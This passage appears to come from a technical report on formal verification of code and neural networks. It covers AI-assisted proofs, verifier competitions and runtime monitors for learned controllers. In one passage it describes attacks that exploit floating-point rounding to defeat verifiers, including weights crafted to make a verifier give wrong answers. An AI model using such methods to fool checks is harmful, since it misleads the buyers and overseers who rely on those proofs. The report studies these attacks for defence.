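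The verified program is smaller than most headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that it was a harness for conversations between two people, not all of `libsignal`. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proofs rely on assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components. Proofs like those for AWS-LC could in principle replace some of these assumptions. The proofs also don't cover the Signal app, so a malicious version could copy messages before encrypting them without contradicting any of the theorems.

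### The specification becomes the bottleneck

The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications. Its main lesson was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Writing specifications for real code also severely tested the research literature, so published descriptions of the protocol didn't always help.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. A reviewer has to read only about 600 lines for the two AWS-LC algorithms. An agent can help with the reading, but then the buyer has to trust the agent, which the kernel was supposed to make unnecessary.

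A separate experiment at Anthropic suggests how much a good specification helps in finding bugs. The company tested whether its Claude Mythos 5 model could rediscover 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. One method was an informal correctness proof, in which the model argued in words that the code was right and looked for the point where the argument failed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found eight of the bugs when the model had only the source code, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the invariant that the code was supposed to obey.

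The difference probably overstates how much a specification would help on a real job. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so by supplying that rule they also told the model where to look. An engineer specifying new code has to write down many rules without knowing which ones the programmer has violated. The score without invariants may also be too high, because later Claude models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Even so, the model was much better at checking a rule than at guessing it, which fits DeepMind's experience with Signal.

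Language models can also propose specifications. Theorem's software derives them from existing code, and Claude derived them from fuzz harnesses. Both methods avoid the shortage of people who can write specifications, but they work only where there is already something to copy. If the library is meant to reject replayed commands but no test checks for this, a model has to infer the rule from context, and an expert has to decide whether the inference is right.

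astrangeattractor points out in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that a prover needs a formal semantics, an exact definition of what each expression in the programming language means, and that old languages such as COBOL may not have one. Agents could write one, as they did for the Arm instructions, but it would become part of the trusted base, so a mistake in it could undermine every proof about programs in that language.

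### What governments already fund

PROVERS in the US and Metron in Britain already fund this field with public money. Realistic tests like those planned for Metron would be very useful because most of the striking results come from companies that sell the models or the verification.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes another effort, a joint project on the millions of lines of old C code in critical infrastructure. The firm thinks AI could cut verification time from "person-years to person-days". It adds that somebody still has to prove this works at scale, which is a fair assessment for large, old codebases. The closest evidence comes from the 123 libraries, but those proofs show that individual entry points won't crash, which is much less than proving properties of a whole control system.

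The Pentagon's draft levels define what a contractor should deliver rather than the tools it should use, so a contractor could presumably meet them with proofs written by a model, provided that an official could rerun the check. This seems right, because if the proof passes and the specification is sound, the software is equally safe whether a person or a model found the proof. But an official who accepts machine-written proofs has more reason to insist on a locked specification, a list of axioms and a second checker, because agents make many more attempts than people do.

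AI could also help at companies like BAE, whose engineers refused to learn annotation languages, by writing the annotations in seconds. But it could produce thousands that would pass verification despite being as weak as the one on BAE's summing loop.

In Dodds's trial, Claude Code sent each request to models on Anthropic's cloud servers. A defence contractor can't do that with classified code, so it would need a capable model running on an approved system. Dodds also calls it "hilariously dangerous" to let an agent run any command on a user's computer. Claude Code asks for confirmation by default, but an agent that stops for permission at every step can't work through millions of lines of code on its own.

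### What is left for the contractors

A contract research firm sells the time of people who can write proofs, and that time is becoming less valuable. Suppose a job costs $1 million: $600,000 for finding the proof, $200,000 for writing the specification, and $200,000 for review and for fitting the proof into the client's build system. If agents do the proof work for a tenth of the price, the job costs $460,000. Even if the proof were free, the job would still cost $400,000, because the agents don't reduce the cost of specification, review, or integration.

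The client saves more than half, but the contractor's fee shrinks too. If the fee is fixed at 7% of the expected cost, it falls from $70,000 to about $32,000, so the firm needs more than twice as many jobs to earn the same amount. It may well find them, because lower prices should attract some clients who had turned down proof. But the additional jobs would mostly need staff who can talk to a client and work out what the software should do.

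Galois promotes the change in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, which argues that if AI can automate the proofs, security may come to depend less on racing to fix the next vulnerability. The firm sells projects of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in that optimism. Dodds was less comfortable with the change in 2025, when he predicted that general AI tools would make much of his field's careful, clever work obsolete.

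The new competitors start from the software side. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, names Axiom, Logical Intelligence and &Truth, all of which are building systems meant to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. Theorem belongs in the same group. &Truth is based in Palo Alto, and its co-founder and co-chief executive, Clark Barrett, is a professor at Stanford.

The market for proofs is unusually easy for a newcomer to enter, because a buyer who doesn't know the supplier can rerun a Lean proof on its own computer. A small firm's theorem is therefore worth as much as a famous firm's. The older contractors had an advantage when a proof depended on large tools such as SAW, since the client had to trust the team as well as the result. That advantage will shrink if AI agents can produce full proofs in Lean or Rocq at a reasonable price.

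Reputation still matters for work that no kernel can check. Metz points out that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it. Specifying how a drone or a radio should behave takes knowledge of the mission, the hardware and the likely attackers. Established firms have some of that knowledge, as well as security clearances and long relationships with the agencies, none of which a start-up can generate with a model. The established firms could also sell independent reviews of specifications that other companies have verified, a service that governments have rarely paid for and will need more of as proofs become more common.

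## Proving properties of neural networks

The proofs described so far concern programs whose every line an engineer can explain. A neural network's code is also short and easy to explain. It multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answers to the next layer. Engineers could prove this code correct by the methods Galois used on AES and still not know whether the network will steer an aircraft the wrong way, because that depends on the weights, which come from training.

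Engineers verified AWS-LC piece by piece, but they can't do the same with a neural network. Nobody can say what a particular weight should be, so the parts have no specifications and the tool must reason about the whole network at once. *DeepSafe* (2017) adds that developers train and test networks on a finite set of examples, then expect them to behave well on untested inputs.

Most of the networks in this field use the ReLU function, which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Each ReLU acts like an "if" statement with two branches, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 paths, far too many for a tool to follow one at a time.

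### What engineers can state about a network

Because the weights have no specification, the properties have to be about inputs and outputs. Three kinds are common:

- **Output bounds:** for every input in a given range, the output stays within a given range.
- **Local robustness:** the network gives the same class to every input within distance ε of a chosen input. Distance usually means the largest change to any single value, so with ε = 3 each colour value in a photograph may move by up to 3 of its 255 levels.
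- **Monotonicity:** raising a certain input never lowers the output (or never raises it).

Collins Aerospace has published three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings, with properties of all three kinds. According to the company's description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 readings, and the monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20%. A maintenance engineer could see why each property matters. For example, the network shouldn't predict a longer life for a bearing that shows more signs of wear.

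Most robustness properties are local, meaning they hold only around one chosen input. A global version would require any two nearby inputs to produce similar outputs. To check this, a tool has to analyse two copies of the network side by side over the whole range of inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

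Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The property to prove is y ≥ −0.25.

**Intervals.** The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1 gives y ≥ −1, which is too weak because the method ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. Treating ranges separately caused the same kind of false alarm in the midpoint calculation.

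A linear relaxation can keep some of that connection by bounding h2 with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU never rises above the line joining its two end points, so h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, h1 equals x1 + x2. Together, these give y ≥ x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2. The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y ≥ −0.5, which is better but still not enough.

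Splitting on the ReLU gives exactly two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2x2, which is at least 0. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0. Since y ≥ 0 in both cases, the property holds.

The tool could instead split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x1 at 0.25 and 0.5 and repeats the linear relaxation on each of the three pieces, the bounds are −0.2, −0.15 and about −0.17. All three are above −0.25, so this also works, though it takes one more case than splitting on the ReLU.

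| Method | Bound on y | Proves y ≥ −0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | No |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | No |
| Linear relaxation, x1 cut into three | −0.2 | Yes |
| Split on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0 | Yes |

CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, does the straight-line calculation for every ReLU in a large network. It is fast and runs well on graphics processors, but when it fails to prove a property, the user doesn't know whether the property is false or the bound was too loose. Branch-and-bound adds the splitting. It computes a bound, stops if that settles the question, and otherwise divides the problem in two and tries each half. α,β-CROWN combines the two techniques. It also adjusts the slopes of its lower lines to tighten the result, although that would not have helped here, because the property needed only the upper line for h2.

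Reluplex, an exact method, searches for an input that breaks the property. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. In the small network, it might begin with x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.3. Then y = −0.3, which would break the property, but a ReLU with input 0 can't return 0.3. Lowering h2 to 0 raises y to 0. Raising x1 to 0.3 to match h2 also raises h1 to 0.3, so y is again 0. After a few failed repairs (five in the 2017 experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into two cases by the sign of x1 − x2, finds no counterexample in either, and reports that the property holds.

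Reluplex saves time by delaying this splitting. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), by the same group, explains that a network without its activation functions is a set of linear formulas, which standard methods handle easily. The "ifs" in the activation functions make verification difficult, but Reluplex can often ignore many of them. Marabou succeeded Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the original algorithm to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

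### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether some input breaks a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Katz and colleagues prove this by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", to be solved by making each letter true or false so that every clause holds. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when at least one letter is true and 0 when none is, so a single ReLU can evaluate a clause. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. It then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A method that quickly settled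 every question about networks would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which people have been trying to do for half a century.

The result is about the worst case. On the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. But neither the purchaser nor the supplier can tell from a network's size how long verification will take.

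### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried people who have to fit such software onto certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

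Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

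Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the "clear" score stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and slow | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: never "clear" with an intruder directly ahead | Both proved for 42 | 11 hours |
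| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | Each proved for 1 | 89 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | No answer for the 1 tested | – |
| 8: after "weak left" and with large vertical separation, only "clear" or "weak left" | False for the 1 tested | 11 hours |

Checking property 8 exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the property. ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to verification because its table already defined good advice, and few networks have anything like it.

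General-purpose tools did badly on these networks. On eight simpler problems, with a four-hour limit on each, two leading SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

The ACAS Xu networks have remained the standard test. The annual competition uses 186 questions about them and allows 116 seconds for each, whereas Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours per network on property 1. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, has used them in a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since its first 2026 release. However, these networks were an early prototype, and a tool that does well on networks with 13,000 parameters and five inputs may fail completely on one that processes camera images.

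### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each set of questions gets 100. A tool can therefore earn a high total by beating its rivals, even if it leaves most of the questions unanswered.

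α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools in the 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July. It also won in 2025, and had earlier received the award for the highest score (VNN-COMP, 2021). The next table covers the seven tools that finished the 2025 competition. Its figures for questions answered and errors come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They counted errors twice, once accepting only exact counterexamples and once allowing a discrepancy of one millionth. The totals also include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

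| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Answered in 2025 | Errors, exact | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

Vibecheck, a new verifier from Stony Brook University in New York, came second in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. It finished nine places above nnenum, a verifier the same group had been developing for years. AI can evidently reduce the work of building verifiers as well as writing proofs. But no kernel checks Vibecheck's answers, so users have to trust it when it reports that a property holds.

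Another entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It came ninth, ahead of four more ambitious tools. Its developer wanted to find out which questions are now too easy to separate good verifiers from mediocre ones.

Engineers shouldn't use the ranking to pick a single tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found that the leading verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many questions that the other could not. Running several tools takes only computing time, and a disagreement between them exposes an error.

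### How large a network can be

The largest network in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be checked involve changing anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values at once. The network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool proved the harder properties, since entrants aren't penalized for running out of time.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some image-generating networks in the competition have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so the tool has a small space to search. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, have 3,072 inputs and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in a large language model. Even at that size, the α,β-CROWN team had to simplify them by cutting the number of layers to two or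 three and replacing one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed in 2026 give a better idea of what tools can prove. He trained them specifically to be robust and easy to verify, and then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. "Proved" here means that the network classifies the image correctly and the tool proved that no change within the limit alters the answer. Three of the six are typical:

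| Images and permitted change per colour value | Correct | Proved | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. A client who wanted proofs for changes of 8 levels, which are barely visible, would have to accept a network that gets 43% of unaltered pictures wrong. For most uses, the proofs would not be worth that loss of accuracy. Verification also took a lot of computing. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 questions, and those alone used about 35 days of computing.

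### Robust around every photograph and still wrong

Suppose a city buys a network that recognises road signs. The supplier proves that the network gives the correct answer for each of 10,000 test photographs, even if every colour value changes by up to 15 levels. This would be far beyond the results in the table above, and the buyer might reasonably conclude that the network is safe.

Moving the camera sideways by one pixel changes some colour values along the edge of a red border on a white background by 200 levels or more. The new photograph looks the same to a driver, but it lies outside the region that the proof covers. So does a photograph with snow on the sign, a sticker across it or the sun behind it. The network could therefore misread the next stop sign as a speed limit even if all 10,000 theorems are true.

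The competition's sign recognisers illustrate the gap. Researchers in Romania trained networks on German road signs and wrote 45 robustness questions, using three photographs for each of three networks and changes of 1 to 15 levels. Even on types of sign that also exist in Germany, one network classified only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs correctly, compared with 96% of German test signs, a drop that can't be predicted from a proof about three German photographs.

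Local robustness is even weaker because its usual definition leaves out the correct answer. It compares the network's answer for an input only with its answers for nearby inputs. A network that calls every photograph a stop sign is therefore perfectly robust, just as the midpoint function that always returns a meets its specification.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One set of questions in the competition covers movements of a camera in a room, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. In another, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to determine whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. This is closer to what engineers want, but the proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce, so that network becomes part of the trusted base.

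Local robustness is still worth proving against an attacker who can make small changes to a digital image, but it is weak evidence that a camera will work on a wet evening. Specifying what a buyer really wants would require a mathematical definition of "every photograph of a stop sign". Nobody knows how to write that definition, which might also make it unnecessary to train a network.

### Guarantees that are only probable

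Networks too large for exact proof can still have a statistical certificate. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common class.

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, a theorem guarantees that the majority answer stays the same for every input within distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Distance now means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.64 covers a simultaneous change of nearly 3 levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture, but less than half a level in a picture of the size that VGG-16 takes.

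The theorem is exact, but the system has to estimate p from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A supplier who issues 10,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence should expect up to about ten bad ones. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to the network inside it, so a client who runs the network once without noise to save time has no guarantee.

In exchange, the method works on a network of any size, because it runs the network without analysing the weights. The attacker can't influence the noise, so the guarantee covers the worst input within the distance.

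Not all statistical methods share this last advantage. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a mode for large networks that uses conformal prediction, which calculates from sample results a range that should contain a new result with a stated probability. This calculation normally assumes that new inputs arise in the same way as the samples, but an attacker will look for an unusual input.

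SobolBox is even further from proof. It tries many well-spread inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and the errors in the 2025 table support this description. Contracts should therefore distinguish between a proof, a statistical certificate and a search that found no violation, since a supplier could call all three "verified".

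### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers that aim at real proof also make mistakes, often because they assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In the small network above, y is greater than 0 whenever x2 is. But if x1 = 1 and x2 is one billionth, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to 1, and the computer returns y = 0. So a proof that y is positive whenever x2 is would hold in exact arithmetic but not on the computer.

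An attacker can exploit this difference. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched efficiently for inputs that disproved an exact verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks whose weights made a bound-propagation verifier return wrong results. A government that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust should take the second attack seriously, because the supplier chooses the weights.

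*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the usual verifiers prove facts about an ideal network with full precision, when they should target the version the buyer runs on a particular chip. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between chips and software libraries. The seL4 developers dealt with a similar gap for code by checking the compiled program. For a neural network, an engineer would also have to fix the hardware, the library and the order of operations.

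In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results. Allowing a discrepancy of one millionth raised NNV's errors from none to 19 and SobolBox's from 55 to 437. Under a compromise the organisers added in 2026, a counterexample that misses by no more than one ten-thousandth in the output still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence that another tool's proof was wrong. This is fair to the competitors, but an engineer whose network comes that close to breaking a safety limit should probably treat the property as false.

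The tools can also have ordinary bugs. To catch them, the organisers include questions with known answers. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of which have solutions, in much the same way as the NP-completeness proof. For another, SoundnessBench, the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples where standard attacks were unlikely to find them. In the 2025 version every property was false, so any tool that reported a proof almost certainly had a bug.

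A verifier's finding that a property is false deserves more trust than a finding that it is true, because it comes with an input that violates the property, and anyone can run the network on that input to check. Most tools supply no evidence when they find that a property is true. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for proofs about code.

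Some researchers have begun to address rounding. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restarted from the original equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. PyRAT's developers now say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses rounding and cites a robustness certifier that is itself formally verified. A slower tool of this kind may suit a safety-critical purchase better than the competition winner.

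### Who paid for the tools and who uses them

Universities develop most verifiers, often with government research money. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge support from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the US National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme. The acknowledgement covers their report's contributors as a group, so it doesn't show how much DARPA spent on any one tool.

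Intel paid for part of the work on Reluplex at Stanford, and Katz and colleagues thank an official of the US Federal Aviation Administration for his comments. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, later co-founded &Truth.

PyRAT comes from the French atomic energy commission, whose earlier tool Caveat helped Airbus replace some tests on the A380. The commission and MathWorks paid the computing costs of the 2025 competition. Academics can get a free PyRAT licence, but the source code is closed, so an outside reviewer may have to trust the tool's answers without being able to read the program.

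Collins has been the most visible contractor in this field. Its remaining-life networks have been in the competition since 2022, and it offered them to give researchers a realistic problem from future aircraft electronics. Galois and Kestrel entered no tool in 2025 or 2026. Their expertise is in proving properties of code that people designed, and much less of it applies to trained weights.

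## Assuring aircraft and vehicles that contain learned components

Formal-verification contractors can still use their expertise on an aircraft that contains a neural network, because most of the software around the network is ordinary code. When engineers can't fully verify the network, they try to prove that the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does, or as long as the network's errors stay within a stated limit.

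The usual tests of aircraft software are of little help with learned components. Panellists at a Computing Research Association workshop (2020) pointed out that a single test can satisfy DO-178C's code coverage measure for a neural network while showing almost nothing about whether the network classifies its inputs correctly.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, an untrusted controller operates the vehicle while trusted software monitors it. A common design, called Simplex, has a monitor that measures the vehicle's state, a switching rule that determines when the learned controller must give up control, and a backup controller simple enough to verify. Engineers prove that these parts work, so they don't have to prove anything about the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the switching rule as a boundary within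 which the learned controller may stay in control.

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a wall at v = 10 m/s. The backup brakes at a = 5 m/s², but the brakes take hold t = 0.3 seconds after the monitor decides to switch. The drone covers vt = 3 m during that delay and another v²/(2a) = 10 m while braking to a halt. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the distance to the wall falls to 13 m. It recalculates this limit as the speed changes, and at 5 m/s the limit is only 4 m.

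The formula comes from physics and a short proof, but engineers have to measure a and t on the real drone. If one of the assumptions behind the calculation is wrong, 13 m may not be enough:

| What differs from the calculation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 m |
| The monitor checks the distance only ten times a second | 14 m |
| The true speed is 11 m/s | 15.4 m |
| The brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | 15.5 m |
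| The drone accelerates at 5 m/s² during the delay | 16.5 m |

The last case is easy to miss. The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the network is still flying the drone and may speed it up. A verified design has to prevent this acceleration or account for it.

Sensor error can also break the guarantee, even when the monitor, the rule and the backup all work as specified. If the sensor reads 1.5 m too long, it shows 13 m when the wall is 11.5 m away. The drone travels 3 m during the delay and has 8.5 m left for braking, so it hits the wall at about 3.9 m/s. If engineers know that the sensor never errs by more than 1.5 m, they can restore the guarantee by making the drone switch to the backup at a reading of 14.5 m. But a sensor's laser may pass straight through a glass wall, and then no margin helps because the reading never reaches the limit.

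Wide margins also restrict how a vehicle can operate. A drone that needs 16.5 m to stop can't fly at full speed in a courtyard 15 m deep. DARPA's *ANSR* programme page says that a monitor and backup keep a vehicle safe, but that frequent switching to the backup compromises the mission.

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air as a hovering drone can, so its backup must keep it flying. In 2014 the US Air Force began to field such a backup on its F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

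The system has saved several pilots, which is good evidence that automatic takeover can work in service, but weaker evidence that it would work with learned controllers. A trained pilot rarely flies on a course to hit the ground, but a network may err so often that the backup flies much of the mission.

NASA has also worked with Galois on Copilot, a language for writing monitors. Engineers define the conditions to watch, and Copilot generates the C code. A companion tool from Galois proves that the generated code matches the definition. This is ordinary program verification, so contract firms are well placed to do it. The proof removes one source of error from the monitor, but it can't establish that the monitor watches for the right conditions.

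### Closed-loop reachability

Runtime assurance assumes the network might produce any output. Engineers can often restrict it less if they know how the network, the controller and the vehicle affect one another. Closed-loop reachability starts with every state the vehicle might be in, calculates every state it could enter one step later, and repeats. The vehicle is safe if none of these states is unsafe.

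In a simple example, an aircraft must stay within 2.5 m of the centre line of a taxiway. Once a second, a network estimates the aircraft's distance x from the line, and the controller steers the aircraft back towards the line by half the estimated distance. If the estimate is x + e, where e is the error, the new distance is x − (x + e)/2, or x/2 − e/2.

If the aircraft starts within 2 m of the line and e never exceeds 1 m in either direction, the aircraft is within 2/2 + 1/2 = 1.5 m after one second and within 1.25 m after two. The limit keeps shrinking towards 1 m. An engineer only needs to check the first step, because it shows that every state within 2 m leads to another state within 2 m. The aircraft therefore stays within 2 m of the line for as long as it taxis.

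If the error e can reach 3 m, the limits are 2.5 m after one second and 2.75 m after two, so the aircraft may leave its permitted strip. A proof about the network alone would not show this, because whether a 3 m error is dangerous depends on the steering and the taxiway's width.

This example has one variable and a simple formula, but real vehicles have many variables and curved motion, so tools enclose the set of states the vehicle can reach in a larger, simpler shape. Each step can add a little excess, as the separate ranges did in the midpoint example. After enough steps, the shape may include a crash state that the vehicle could never reach.

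### Contracts between components

The taxiing calculation can also be run in reverse to find the largest error the network can be allowed. For the aircraft never to leave the 2.5 m strip, 2.5/2 + e/2 must be no more than 2.5, so e must be no more than 2.5 m. The network's contract can then be that its estimate is never wrong by more than 2.5 m. The controller's contract is to remove half of whatever distance the network reports. If both contracts hold, the aircraft stays in the strip.

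As with the drone contracts in INSPECTA, engineers can then replace the network without repeating the proof about steering.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates the backward step. It leaves the network out of the analysis and calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the system is still safe. This assumption can be more permissive than a single limit on error, because the error an aircraft can tolerate depends on its position. An aircraft on the centre line can tolerate an estimate that is wrong by up to 5 m, because the controller would move it only 2.5 m. At the edge of the strip, the same error in the wrong direction would take it outside.

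The contracts can depend on each other. The network's contract may guarantee accuracy only while the line is in view, and the line may stay in view only if the controller has kept the aircraft near it. This mutual dependence is sound if each guarantee relies only on what happened earlier. The aircraft starts with the line in view, so the first estimate is accurate, so the controller keeps the aircraft near the line for the next estimate, and so on by induction.

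Someone still has to show that the network behaves as promised. A verifier such as Marabou might prove this for a small network that takes a few sensor readings, but for a network that takes camera images, it is hard even to state what the verifier should prove.

### Why perception is the hard case

Distance to a wall can be measured, but nobody has a formula that defines a pedestrian or a stop sign. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* points out that developers use machine learning mostly where they have no good definition like this. Learned components are therefore the least likely to have a specification, although they need one most. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, cite an earlier survey of robot verification, which found that formalisation was the most difficult task and concluded that the methods it covered did not supply "sufficient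 evidence for public trust and certification".

One way around the problem is to measure how often the network is wrong and include that error rate in the proof. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the camera and network as a component that reports each possible position with a certain probability. A model checker can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

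The answer is reliable only if the assumed rates are accurate. Suppose a network badly misjudges the aircraft's position in 1% of pictures. One bad estimate does no harm, but two in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent and the camera takes one picture a second, the risk in a five-minute taxi is about 3%. If fog or glare makes errors cluster, so that half of all bad estimates are immediately followed by another, the network still errs on 1% of pictures but the risk rises to just over 50%. Knowing the 1% figure is therefore not enough to determine the risk.

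The other way is to rely on a monitor, but a monitor has no access to the true position either, so it has to compare the network's estimate with something else, such as satellite navigation or the laws of motion. At 5 m/s, with its nose within 10 degrees of the centre line, an aircraft moves sideways by less than 0.9 m in a second. If the network's estimate jumps by 3 m in that time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong and the monitor can stop the aircraft. A network that steadily follows the wrong painted line produces no jump, so this check would not detect the error.

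To avoid hitting pedestrians, a car could carry a laser sensor that detects solid objects without classifying them, and brake for all of them. The engineers then don't need a definition of "pedestrian", although the car will also brake for an empty cardboard box. If the car ignored small objects, it would brake less often but might not brake for a child.

### TaxiNet

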